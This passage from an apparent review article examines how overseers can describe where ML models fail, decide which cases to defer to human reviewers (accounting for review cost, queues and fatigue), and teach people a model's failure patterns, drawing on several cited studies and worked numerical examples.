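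Narrow rules give unreliable estimates because they cover small groups. Yang and colleagues resampled their data 300 times and found that the measured difference from the average varied much more for groups with fewer than 50 training cases. Testing on held-out data removed the tendency to exaggerate the difference, but not the random variation. Multiplying the difference by the group's size, as many methods do, didn't solve this. In one simulation, a group with a real difference made up 8% of the data and a group with none made up 15%. With only 30 cases from the first group, the weighted score ranked the other group higher more than 20% of the time. An error rate is easier to estimate than the full range of outcomes they studied, so 50 cases is not a universal minimum, but error rates should also vary more in small groups.

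Konforti and colleagues prefer small, uniform slices because a broad description can also hide several distinct problems. A model that does badly on photos of men with blond hair may fail on the young ones for one reason and on those with rosy cheeks for another, and a developer who sees only "men with blond hair" may fix neither problem. An overseer who would send all these photos to the same reviewer anyway may do just as well with one broad rule, which is simpler.

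### Failures that the test data does not contain

Error coverage is a share of the errors in the test data, and a search can't describe a failure that never occurs there. Stringham and colleagues point out that, likewise, nobody can teach users to watch for a pattern that is absent from the dataset. Rare kinds of cases are often absent by chance. If a kind makes up one case in 1,000, a test set of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none. Even if it contains one or two, most search methods will ignore a group that small.

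Other cases are missing because the developer never collected them. Suppose a lender's model errs on 5% of the cases in a test set, and the lender's rules cover 42% of those errors. The lender then accepts applications from a second country, which make up 10% of the total. The model gets 20% of them wrong, and the rules cover none of those errors. In 10,000 applications, the model now makes 450 errors on the old kind, of which the rules cover 189, and 200 on the new kind. Error coverage has fallen from 42% to 29%, although every rule is as accurate as before.

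The lender can only discover this by checking a random sample of unflagged applications, taken from current applications and not from the old test set. The sample will show roughly how common the missing errors are, but it won't describe them. If a reviewer finds three errors in 100 unflagged applications, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 1% to 8%. With 27 errors in 900, it narrows to about 2% to 4%.

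## Using descriptions to decide which cases to defer

A failure description shows where a model does badly, but deferring those cases only helps if whoever takes over does better. Suppose a model misreads 35% of a certain kind of X-ray. If the only doctor on duty misreads 40% of them, sending them to the doctor leads to more mistakes, even if the description is true and stable.

### When deferring a region pays

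An overseer can decide separately for each region, meaning the set of cases that fit a description. Deferring a region pays only if, within that region,

fallback's error rate + review cost < model's error rate

The fallback is the person or system that takes over. The review cost is the price of one review divided by the price of one error, so it is 0.05 if a review costs $5 and an error costs $100.

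In the 1,000-case example from the first section, the model makes 50 errors, an error rate of 5.0%. The narrow rule flags 37 cases with 13 errors, and the wider rule flags 99 cases with 21 errors. The table shows the error rate over all 1,000 cases when a reviewer decides the flagged cases. It does not account for the time or money spent on reviews.

| Reviewer's error rate on flagged cases | Total error rate, narrow rule | Total error rate, wider rule |
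|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| 40% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

Under the narrow rule, a reviewer who errs on 10% of the deferred cases makes 3.7 errors on average, compared with the model's 13. A reviewer who errs on 40% makes 14.8 on average, which is worse than not deferring. Deferral reduces errors only when the reviewer's error rate is below the model's error rate in the region, 35.1%.

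In the row for 20%, the narrow rule lowers the total error rate from 5.0% to 4.4%, while the wider rule lowers it only to 4.9% and requires 62 more reviews. The wider rule still passes the test because its region error rate is 21.2%. But the 62 extra cases contain only 8 errors, so reviewing them lowers the total only if the reviewer errs on fewer than 12.9% of them. An overseer should therefore apply the test to each group of cases that a wider rule adds, as well as to the wider rule as a whole.

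Whether the extra cases are worth reviewing can also depend on the price of a review. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, a reviewer who errs on 10% of cases prevents 9.3 errors under the narrow rule, which saves $930 for $185 of reviews. Reviewing the 62 extra cases prevents another 1.8 errors, which saves $180 but costs $310.

The overseer has to measure the reviewer's error rate on cases from the region itself. A blurred X-ray is hard for people too, so a doctor who errs on 5% of all X-rays may err on 30% of the flagged ones. The overseer can have the doctor judge a sample of flagged cases without seeing the model's answers. If the result is close to break-even, 37 cases are too few to decide whether to defer, because the model's true error rate in the region could be anywhere from 22% to 51%. The calculation applies only when the reviewer's answer replaces the model's, not when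 a person sees the model's answer and decides whether to rely on it.

### Learned deferral

A rule treats all the cases in a region alike. Learned deferral trains a model to decide for each case whether to answer or to pass it to a person. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, set out the best possible rule for this. Count a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0. If the system answers, it does best to choose the most probable label, and its expected cost is 1 minus that label's probability. If it defers, the expected cost is 1 minus the probability that the person is right. So it should defer exactly when

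P(person is right, given this case) > P(most probable label, given this case)

This is the same comparison as for a region, applied to a single case and without a review cost.

The gain comes from differences within a region. Suppose that 20 of the 37 flagged cases contain 11 of the 13 model errors, and that the reviewer gets 20% of cases wrong, whatever their kind. Deferring all 37 leaves 7.4 errors. Deferring only those 20 leaves 6 errors, 4 by the reviewer and 2 by the model, and requires 17 fewer reviews. A more precise rule could do the same if some recorded feature separated the 20 cases from the other 17, but a neural network can also use patterns that nobody has named.

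To train such a system, developers need the person's answers to the training cases as well as the correct ones. The network gets one extra output, "defer", next to the ordinary labels. A standard training loss for one case is

loss = −log(probability of the correct label) − R × log(probability of "defer")

where R is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. The first part rewards the network for answering correctly, and the second rewards it for deferring, but only on cases where the person was right. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested a deferring network on small photos of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its accuracy was about 95% when asking a person cost nothing, and about 88% when the cost was so high that asking was no longer worthwhile.

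Learned deferral can't use information that only the person has. Suppose a model reads 80% of a certain kind of X-ray correctly. A doctor reads 95% correctly for patients she knows and 55% for patients she doesn't, and each group makes up half the cases. A system given only the X-ray estimates the doctor's accuracy at 75% and never defers, so 80% of the answers are right. If the system were also told which patients she knows, it could defer those cases and 87.5% would be right. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the best system without this information generally performs worse than one that has it. A rule based on recorded features has the same problem, but people can read the rule and may notice what is missing. The hospital could then add "unless the doctor knows the patient".

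The network is more accurate than a rule, but its deferrals are harder to explain and correct. The overseer can still count the errors among the deferred cases and among the rest, but can't read which kinds of case the network defers. A rule lets the overseer tell a rejected borrower why nobody looked at the application, or delete a condition that turns out to be false. To correct a network, a developer has to retrain it and check whether the change had other effects. The overseer could use a rule search like FreaAI's to describe the cases the network defers, instead of the cases a model gets wrong, but the rules would only approximate what the network does.

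### Trees that can defer

*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) combines readable rules with a complex model. It uses short decision trees in which each leaf either gives an answer or defers. The first tree passes its deferred cases to a second, which may pass some to a third, and the last tree can pass what remains to a black box, a model too complex to read. In the experiments, the black box is usually XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees.

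For a given fallback, the training program looks for the tree with the lowest value of

τ × (leaves − 1) + number of errors + η × number of deferred cases

where τ is a penalty for complexity and η is the cost of deferring one case. As a result, a leaf defers only if the fallback's error rate there plus η is below the error rate of the leaf's best answer. This is the same test as for a region, with η as the review cost.

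The whole sequence can be written as one list of "if … then …, otherwise" rules. Heile and colleagues prove that each leaf that gives an answer becomes exactly one rule. In their bike rental example, the two trees have 13 leaves in total and 5 of them defer, so the list has 8 rules, followed by "otherwise, use the black box". The list stays short because a case reaches the second tree's rules only if none of the first tree's rules applied, so the later rules don't have to repeat the earlier conditions. An overseer can also read off which cases go to the black box. These cases fall in one of the first tree's two deferring leaves and one of the second tree's three, so there are at most six combinations of conditions.

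The table shows accuracy on five of the datasets when the trees could pass at most 25% of cases to the black box.

| Dataset | One tree, no deferral | Defer trees, at most 25% deferred | XGBoost for every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 86.0% | 86.7% | 87.0% |
| Bike | 93.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| California | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Phishing | 95.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| RL | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% |

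On three of these datasets, the defer trees almost matched XGBoost, but on RL they closed only about half the gap. They needed to defer about 40% of cases to come within 2 percentage points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets in the study. The earlier methods that Heile and colleagues tested needed to defer most cases to come that close.

The black box is software, so these results don't show how well the trees would work with a human reviewer. The training program also refits the black box at each stage, giving extra weight to the deferred cases and those close to them, and a doctor can't be retrained that way. A single defer tree needs only the fallback's answers to the training cases, so a hospital could build one for a doctor who had already judged a few thousand X-rays. The hospital should still check the tree on new cases. Heile and colleagues found that the black box's error rate on deferred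 test cases could be more than ten times the simple tree's error rate on the cases it kept.

### Asking a person about one concept

Pugnana and colleagues let a concept bottleneck model, the type that CB-SLICE examines, defer to a person at both of its stages. It can defer on a single concept, such as "cone-shaped bill", and then continue on its own, or it can leave the final answer to the person.

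On the small photos, the concepts couldn't separate some classes, such as deer and cats. When the model could ask a person without a penalty, it reached 98.4% accuracy and left about 18% of the final answers to a person. Accuracy was 91.9% if it could defer only final answers and 90.7% if only concepts. When the penalty for asking was high, accuracy fell to 82.9%, about the same as for a concept model that never defers. These figures are probably too optimistic, because the researchers assumed people were always right about the concepts, and the 18% doesn't include questions about concepts.

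In a test with bird photos, people made mistakes about the concepts, and letting the model defer some concepts to them no longer improved the final accuracy. Deferring still helped in individual cases. For a photo of a sparrow partly hidden by grass, the model deferred 5 of its 112 concepts to a person, including ones about the bird's underparts, back and bill. The person's answers changed the model's prediction from the wrong species to the right one.

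The list of concepts shows the reviewer what to look at, unlike a bare request for review. But each list explains only one deferral. To get a failure description, someone would have to count which concepts appear most often in the lists, write a condition such as "bill partly hidden", and measure the error rate on photos that fit it.

### People's rules for where to trust a model

An overseer can also describe where a model does well and defer everything else. Lai, Carton and colleagues tested this in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) with a model that detects toxic comments. They had tried an earlier version of the model in a Reddit community, whose moderators asked them to switch it off because it reported too many harmless comments.

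The researchers asked 240 crowdworkers to write keyword rules for reporting toxic comments. Half worked with Wikipedia comments, the kind the model had learned from, and half with Reddit comments. They could search for a word and read the matching comments, but had no accuracy figures. A quarter of the crowdworkers saw no model predictions and wrote plain keyword filters, which report every comment that contains the word. The others saw the model's predictions and wrote rules that report a comment only if it contains the keyword and the model predicts that it is toxic. Some of them also saw the words behind each prediction highlighted, and some were also given a list of the words the model used most.

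The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that are really toxic. On Reddit, the model by itself had a precision of just 58%, even when it reported only comments it rated at least 93% likely to be toxic. Its F1, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.8 on Wikipedia and 0.6 on Reddit.

The rules raised precision compared with the model alone on both sites (p < 0.001). On Wikipedia, where the model alone already beat plain keyword filters, the model and rules together did best. On Reddit, rules had about the same average precision with or without the model (p = 0.86). When the researchers treated each person's rules as a set, people who had seen the list of the model's most used words did worse than those who wrote plain filters (p = 0.004).

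On Wikipedia, one common swear word was a good sign of an attack, but Reddit users often write it in friendly comments. Yet between 55% and 59% of the people who saw the model's predictions for Reddit chose it as a rule. It wasn't among the ten most popular choices of people who wrote plain filters. But the model also made some ordinary words useful. "You" would be a very poor plain filter, but it worked well as a rule on Wikipedia because the model could usually tell a personal attack from a harmless use of the word.

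The study ignored toxic comments that no rule matched, as many moderators do for lack of time. In work where a missed case does harm, such as reading X-rays, everything outside the trusted region would have to go to a person. The crowdworkers were not moderators, and most wrote only slightly more than the required ten rules. Experienced moderators might do better, particularly on a site they know well.

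### Comparing rules with a confidence threshold

There is limited evidence on whether a set of rules works better than the most obvious alternative, deferring the cases with the lowest confidence. Ackerman and colleagues compared the two on stored data and found that their rules' advantage shrank on new cases. Heile and colleagues included a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that deferred when its estimated probability was close to 50%. On the four datasets they examined most closely, the defer trees were more accurate at equal deferral rates. But logistic regression is often less accurate than trees even without deferral, so this comparison is weak evidence about the threshold itself. Lai and colleagues give the precision of a threshold on Reddit, but don't compare it with the rules at the same number of reported comments.

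None of these three studies tested both methods in real use with the same number of reviews. A company could run such a test with fairly little work, because only cases that one method flags and the other doesn't can affect the result. If each method flags 100 of 1,000 cases and 40 cases are on both lists, the company needs to compare the reviewer's and the model's answers only on the 120 cases that are on one list.

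### When reviewers can't keep up

A fixed rule flags the same kinds of case however many are already waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add the queue to the calculation. Their system should defer a language model's answer only if

cost of an error × probability that the answer is wrong > review cost + expected extra cost of a longer queue

The right side grows with the queue, so the system should defer more selectively when more cases are waiting. In the experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. Reviewers finish a case in 35% of rounds, so a case takes them about three rounds on average. By the formula, the system should defer the last case of the day if the model's error rate on such cases is above 31% when no cases are waiting, 65% when four are waiting, and 91% when seven are.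 Earlier in the day, the error-rate limit is never below 31%, because an extra case can also delay later ones.

At these prices, cases in the narrow rule's region from the 1,000-case example, where the error rate is 35.1%, would be worth reviewing at the end of the day only if the queue were empty. The 62 extra cases covered by the wider rule would never be worth reviewing then. An overseer with several descriptions should therefore rank them by error rate and, when a backlog forms, stop deferring cases from the regions with the lowest rates first. Saketos and colleagues assume that reviewers are always right, so the error rate needed to justify a review would be higher in practice.

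Their system also has to learn the model's error rates while it runs, and it finds out whether an answer was right only if a person reviews it. Suppose the model is right half the time on some kind of question but happens to get the first three right, a one in eight chance. A system that assumes from this that the model is reliable stops deferring such questions and never discovers its mistake. The method of Saketos and colleagues instead uses a cautious estimate of the model's accuracy, near the low end of what the data allow, so it keeps deferring until it has enough evidence.

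This caution mattered most where the model's confidence was misleading. The researchers measured confidence by how many of 20 attempts at a question gave the same answer. On medical exam questions, the larger of their two main models was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 attempts agreed. They measured each method's extra loss compared with the best policy for someone who already knew the true error rates. On the medical questions, a method that treated the confidence scores as accurate had 20 to 65 times the extra loss of their best method. On mathematics questions, where the scores were more accurate, that method often did about as well as the cautious approach.

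Readable descriptions could replace the confidence levels in this method. A short list of descriptions would then help, because the system has to learn a separate error rate for each group, and the guaranteed limit on the extra loss grows with the number of groups.

### When reviewers get tired

Reviewers' error rates change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of the healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. If a reviewer's error rate on flagged cases rose by the same 11 percentage points, from 10% to 21%, the narrow rule would still reduce errors, from the model's 13 to about 8. But on the 62 extra cases that the wider rule defers, the reviewer would make about 13 errors, compared with the model's 8.

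The best rule for learned deferral stays the same, except that the person's probability of being right now depends on the time. Mou and colleagues tried two ways of estimating this probability. One trains a separate deferral setting for each position in a session, so the 40th case is treated differently from the 5th. The other uses a network that also receives the reviewer's recent results. They tested both on small photos, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators over 50 photos.

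| Accuracy of model and reviewer together | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same deferral setting throughout | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate setting for each position | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Network with recent results | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Same network, without the results | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, but there were only 200 answers per annotator, so the small gain for annotator 54 could be due to chance.

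The separate settings do about as well as the network, which is encouraging for readable rules. An overseer could add a condition such as "only among the first 30 cases of a session" and might get much of the benefit without tracking anyone's mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that a company could use records of an individual's errors to monitor workers. A reviewer's recent results matter more when the reviewer departs from the usual pattern, for example after a bad night. But once a system stops deferring to a tired reviewer, it gets no new results to show when the reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to find out.

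The number of deferred cases can itself cause the decline. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system called FALCON that counts how many cases the person has already reviewed. It assumes that accuracy rises briefly as the person warms up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k × (cases reviewed − midpoint)))

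One of their example curves has a peak of 95%, a floor of 50% and k = 0.09. If the midpoint is at 50 cases, the reviewer is right 92% of the time after 20 cases, 72.5% after 50 and 53% after 80. This reviewer would make about 3 errors on the 37 cases of the narrow rule, against the model's 13, but about 27 on the 99 cases of the wider rule, against the model's 21. The extra cases do harm because they contain few errors to catch and tire the reviewer for the cases that matter.

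FALCON learns when to defer by trial and error in simulated sessions, within a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases it sends to the person. It was more accurate than earlier methods that left the same share of cases to the model, including with simulated reviewers whose fatigue followed patterns absent from its training. But these reviewers tired exactly according to the formula and recovered only between sessions. Real reviewers take breaks, and in the radiology data that Mou and colleagues used in another test, accuracy partly recovers after midday.

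## Teaching people a model's failure patterns

A loan officer or a radiologist often sees the model's answer to every case and decides whether to use it. A description of the model's failures then helps only if that person knows it, notices when a case fits it, and acts on it. Onboarding is researchers' term for teaching people a model's strengths and weaknesses before they work with it.

Without training, people can badly mispredict how a model will behave. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted its behavior. They overestimated its desirable traits and underestimated its undesirable ones. The effect sizes for the overestimates ranged from 0.74 to 1.19, and researchers usually call 0.8 large.

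### What makes failures learnable

Two models with the same accuracy can differ a lot in how easily people learn when they fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this with an online game. In each round, a worker sees an object on an assembly line and a recommendation from an AI system, Marvin, on whether it is defective. Accepting the recommendation earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and costs 16 cents if Marvin is wrong, so accepting pays only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. The worker can instead press a "compute" button, which gives the right answer but earns nothing. The game decides at random which objects are defective, so workers can't work this out themselves and can earn money only by learning when Marvin fails.

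Workers earned more when the failures fit one simple condition, such as "red and square", than when they fit either of two such conditions. Workers did worse when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible conditions to consider.

Marvin was wrong about all small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, one worker began to reject small red circles but kept accepting small blue ones, and lost money on those too. The worker stopped making most of these mistakes only about 45 rounds into the game. Bansal and colleagues call the belief that Marvin fails only on small red circles over-fitted, because it leaves out some of the failures. The opposite mistake would be to distrust all small shapes.

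The researchers also varied how consistently Marvin failed. In three versions, Marvin made no errors outside the condition and was wrong in 100%, 85% or 70% of the cases that met it. The share of workers who made the best choice rose towards 100% in all three, although more slowly when the failures were less consistent. In a fourth version, Marvin was wrong in 85% of the cases that met the condition and 15% of those that didn't, and the share stayed close to 50% throughout. This may be partly because accepting a recommendation outside the condition earned an average of only 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the other versions, so workers had little reason to trust Marvin even if they understood the pattern. Each version had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter, so the results describe people who did fairly well.

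Most real failure descriptions resemble the fourth version. In the 1,000-case example from the first section, the narrow rule covers 13 of the model's 50 errors. Someone learning only from experience would see a case that fits the rule about once in 27 cases, and would see almost three errors outside the rule for each one inside it. That is a good reason to tell people the rule, but they will still see many errors that it doesn't explain and may stop trusting it.

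Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers should sometimes choose a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier for people to predict. Few researchers have followed this up. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier work has compared different patterns of AI errors.

### Lessons that people write themselves

A teacher can also show people selected examples and let them work out the pattern. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried this with questions about short passages from Wikipedia. They examined one of the best models for this task but found only a few small regions where it failed, so they simulated a model that was always right on some of 11 topics, such as soccer or music, and always wrong on the others.

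Fifty crowdworkers went through nine examples, each from a different topic. For each example, they answered a question, then saw the correct answer and the model's answer. After that, they saw two more examples that marked the edge of the topic and a list of its typical words, and wrote down a lesson about when to trust the model. In a later test, they could answer each of 15 questions themselves or let the model answer, without seeing its answer first.

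Twenty-five of the 50 workers wrote correct lessons. Another 14 described the wrong kind of group or made it too broad or too narrow, for example "AI is good at people" when the model was good at musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. In a comparison group, workers saw highlighted words but no examples from the edge of the topic, and 14 of 50 wrote correct lessons.

Workers who wrote correct lessons scored 62.8 on the test, compared with 53.5 for those who wrote incorrect ones (p = 0.01). The score measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct answer, with 100 for a perfect match. But careful people probably write better lessons and also answer questions better, so the gap doesn't prove that the lessons helped. The taught group as a whole scored 58.2 and an untaught group scored 57.6, but the untaught group had an advantage because they could see the model's answer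 before deciding whether to use it.

Even workers with correct lessons often ignored them. They scored only 53.4 on the questions they left to the model. The simulated model was always right or always wrong on a given topic, so following the lessons would have brought this score close to 100, except on questions from the two topics that had no lesson. Forgetting can't explain this, because their lessons stayed on the screen during the test. They may have been tempted to let the model answer because that saved them from reading the passage.

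### Descriptions shown next to the case

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) made the person's job easier by showing a description only when it applied to the case. They recruited 225 crowdworkers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, a third of the workers had no AI, a third saw a model's answers, and a third saw both the answers and descriptions such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

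The researchers simulated the model and wrote the descriptions themselves, so the descriptions were always true and always appeared on the right cases, which no real system can guarantee. Each worker saw 30 cases. The model was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 in one weak group and 1 of 5 in another. The researchers told workers that the model was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 22 of the 30 cases.

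On hotel reviews, workers with the model and the descriptions were about 14 percentage points more accurate than workers with no AI (95% interval 6 to 22). On birds, the gain was about 8 points (0 to 16). On satellite images, where people alone were already right about 90% of the time, the difference was not significant. These comparisons combine the effect of the descriptions with that of the model. Comparing workers who saw the model with and without the descriptions isolates the effect of the descriptions, and that overall difference was not significant in any of the three tasks.

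The results for single groups are more informative. On two kinds of woodpecker that the model confused, workers who saw only the model's answers did worse than workers with no AI. The descriptions brought accuracy back up, because workers could tell the birds apart once they knew not to trust the model.

On hotel reviews, the descriptions didn't help workers with the cases they described. This is surprising because a review can only be real or fake, so if the model is right on 20% of a group, the opposite answer is right on 80%. A worker who reversed all ten answers in the two weak groups would have got seven right instead of three. Cabrera and colleagues think the workers didn't know whether to override the model. One of their principles was that a description should suggest how to override the model, which an accuracy figure alone doesn't do. The problem would rarely arise in practice,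 since a developer who found such a group could reverse the model's output.

There is only thin evidence for Cabrera and colleagues' further claim that the descriptions made people trust the model more on ordinary cases, because its failures now seemed limited to a few known groups. On birds, for example, workers who saw descriptions were not significantly more accurate on ordinary cases than those who saw only the model's answers, and they did not report more trust in the model.

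### Onboarding with real models

In a 2023 study with real models, Mozannar and colleagues taught people the regions that IntegrAI had found and described. Crowdworkers judged whether a blurred photo of a road contained a traffic light, or answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU with help from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They saw the model's answer each time, along with a box and a confidence score on the photos or a one-sentence explanation for the exam questions.

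Onboarding had one lesson per region, ten for the traffic lights and seven for the exam questions. In each lesson, the person did one example with the model's help and learned whether they and the model were right. They then read a description of the region, the accuracy of people and of the model there, and advice to use or ignore the model. They could also browse other examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

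Some participants also received recommendations during the test. Whenever a case fell into one of the regions, the screen showed that region's description and the advice. About 50 people took part in each condition.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with model, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
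| With onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With practice on Domino's groups, no descriptions | 80.4% | – |

Onboarding raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, a significant gain after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). It also made people faster, at 5.9 seconds per photo instead of 7.8. This is the best evidence so far that teaching people a real model's failure patterns can improve their decisions.

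It is less clear that the descriptions caused the improvement, and practice with feedback may have mattered at least as much. In the last row, people practised on examples from groups found by Domino and learned whether they and the model were right, but read no descriptions. Their gain of 3.2 points wasn't significant, and the researchers conclude that familiarity with the task can't explain the full effect of onboarding. But the difference between the two kinds of training is only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so it could easily be due to chance. IntegrAI's descriptions were also much vaguer for the driving photos than for the exam questions. If the descriptions had caused most of the improvement, onboarding should have helped more with the exam questions.

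The "no onboarding" group also learned something about the model, because everyone first read a card with its average accuracy and its accuracy on a few kinds of photo. Some of this information was impossible to use. The card gave an accuracy of 62% on photos with one to four traffic lights and 86% on photos with none, but a person who knew which kind of photo it was would already have the answer.

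On exam questions, onboarding made no visible difference: the measured effect was −0.6 points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to +4, so a small benefit is still possible. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, which left few questions where ignoring its answer would help. Its explanations also sometimes included statements that it couldn't answer the question, so even people without onboarding had some warning.

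Accuracy on exam questions fell from 75.0% to 69.8% when people got recommendations without onboarding, although the drop was not significant after correction (p = 0.10). They also took 29.5 seconds per question instead of 23.6. In the traffic-light task, people who had both onboarding and recommendations used the button to accept the model's answer on 66.5% of photos, compared with 25.5% for people who had onboarding only. The group with both was 79.9% accurate, close to the model's own accuracy. Overseers who want to show warnings on screen should test them, because advice that appears on every matching case can replace people's judgment instead of improving it.

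### Whether team accuracy is the right measure

Stringham and colleagues argue that the exam result doesn't show that teaching failed. Mozannar and colleagues measured team accuracy, the share of final answers that are right when a person works with a model. A person may learn that the model is weak on a subject and still use its answer because their own guess would be worse.

Team accuracy may not show that a person has learned where a model is weak. Suppose the model gets 45% of the questions on a subject right, and a person working alone gets 40%. If the person learns that the model is weak on this subject and stops using it, team accuracy on the subject falls by five points. If they keep using it, team accuracy stays the same.

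Team accuracy is also hard to measure precisely enough to detect the benefit of training. Suppose people who normally accept the model's answers are taught the narrow rule from the 1,000-case example, which covers 37 cases, 13 of which the model gets wrong. After training, they recognize 70% of the cases that fit the rule, override the model in 60% of those, and are right in 80% of their overrides (all three percentages are invented). They then decide about 16 cases themselves and make 3 errors where the model would have made 5 or 6. The total falls from 50 errors to about 48, which raises team accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. Mozannar and colleagues' averages for exam questions had standard errors of about 1.7 points with 50 people per group. A study would need roughly 570 people per group for an 80% chance of clearly detecting even a 2-point gain.

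Stringham and colleagues therefore measured whether people can predict when the model will fail. They used the exam questions and descriptions from the 2023 study and added questions that fit none of the descriptions. Twenty participants said for each of 20 questions whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. They then learned the descriptions and went through the same questions again.

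Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at predicting the model's failures. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0009), with an effect size of 0.88. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points among people without a graduate background in computer science and by 11 among those with one. The results differed widely between subjects.

| Kind of question | Correct predictions before teaching | After teaching |
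|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Fits none of the taught descriptions | 0% | 63% |
| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The study had no untaught group, so some of the improvement could come from thinking about the same questions a second time. It also didn't test whether people could apply the descriptions to new questions. The 20 participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, who could ask the researchers to explain the task. The researchers had first tried six crowdworkers, but even after rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two to have understood the task. A company with a few hundred clerks can't assume that it will get similar results.

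The design also guaranteed the initial 0% in the row for questions that fit none of the descriptions. The right response was to recognize that no description applied, which nobody could do before learning the descriptions. Five of the 20 questions were of this kind, so if the overall result includes them, they alone add about 16 points to the average, which would be most or all of the gain.

Still, the teaching clearly changed what people believed. All the subjects where predictions improved, except business ethics, appear in the descriptions. Where predictions got worse, people seem to have applied a description that didn't fit. Rereading the questions is unlikely to produce this pattern. So Stringham and colleagues are probably right that people learned something that didn't show up in team accuracy, but their study can't show how much.

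Overseers can get better at predicting a model's failures and still not act on their predictions. The workers in the 2021 study knew the right lesson but often ignored it. A study should therefore record both what people expect of the model and their final answers. It should use new questions and include a randomly chosen group that receives no teaching. It should also compare people's predictions with a very simple strategy. On the exam questions in the 2023 study, always expecting GPT-3.5 to be right would have been correct about 73% of the time.

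*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies of how people understand AI systems, finds that researchers use the concept of a mental model inconsistently and measure it in many ways.

### How people misapply a description

The machine learning result shows how a true description can mislead. One description said the model was likely to fail on questions "related to math and involving quantitative calculations". People apparently thought this included questions about machine learning and statistics, which the model was likely to get right. The number of times people expected the model to succeed on machine learning fell from 7 (50%) to 2 (8%). These counts are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but the number for statistics also fell, from 16 to 10.

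The mistake on moral scenarios was more dangerous. People had learned that the model does well on questions related to sociology, and they seem to have counted moral questions among them. Before the teaching, they expected the model to fail on 16 of the moral questions, and afterwards on only 3. Teaching people where a model is strong can therefore make them rely on it too much in related subjects. If people had learned only the model's weaknesses, they would not have had this reason to change their minds about moral questions.

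More precise wording would help, such as "arithmetic and algebra problems, but not questions about statistical concepts". People also need practice on cases that seem to fit the description but don't. The 2021 study came close to this by showing an example from just outside each topic, but in the 2023 lessons people practised only on examples from inside the regions.

### How many patterns people can use

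Nobody knows how many failure patterns a person can learn, because none of these studies varied the number while keeping everything else the same. Bansal and colleagues found that two conditions were harder to discover than one, but discovering a pattern is different from reading about it. Onboarding with ten regions helped on traffic lights, while onboarding with seven did not help on exam questions, so the number of regions isn't all that matters.

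Stringham and colleagues point out that the burden on users depends on the model. A user could remember GPT-4o's one weak group in school maths much more easily than GPT-3.5 Turbo's five. But avoiding that one group would not prevent most of GPT-4o's errors.

The safest approach for now is to start by teaching the one or two patterns that cause the most harm, and to test people on new cases before adding more. If software can reliably detect when a pattern applies, it can show the description then, so people don't have to remember it. But the workers who ignored their own lessons had them on screen the whole time, so showing people a reminder doesn't guarantee they'll act on it.

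### When people can't do better than the model

Stringham and colleagues leave open what people should do if they know that they shouldn't use a model but can't do the task themselves. This was a serious problem in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), where people in one condition saw a model's two most likely answers. On questions that the model got wrong, they adopted its suggestion 61% of the time and were right in 22.0% of those cases, presumably because the second answer was sometimes correct. When they rejected the suggestion, they were right only 28.9% of the time. So even if people had been warned about every question that the model got wrong, most of their answers to those questions would still have been wrong.

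In another condition of the same study, people completed each task in smaller parts without seeing the model's answers. The researchers did not find the same sign of overreliance there. Splitting a task may help more than a warning, at least if people can do the parts.
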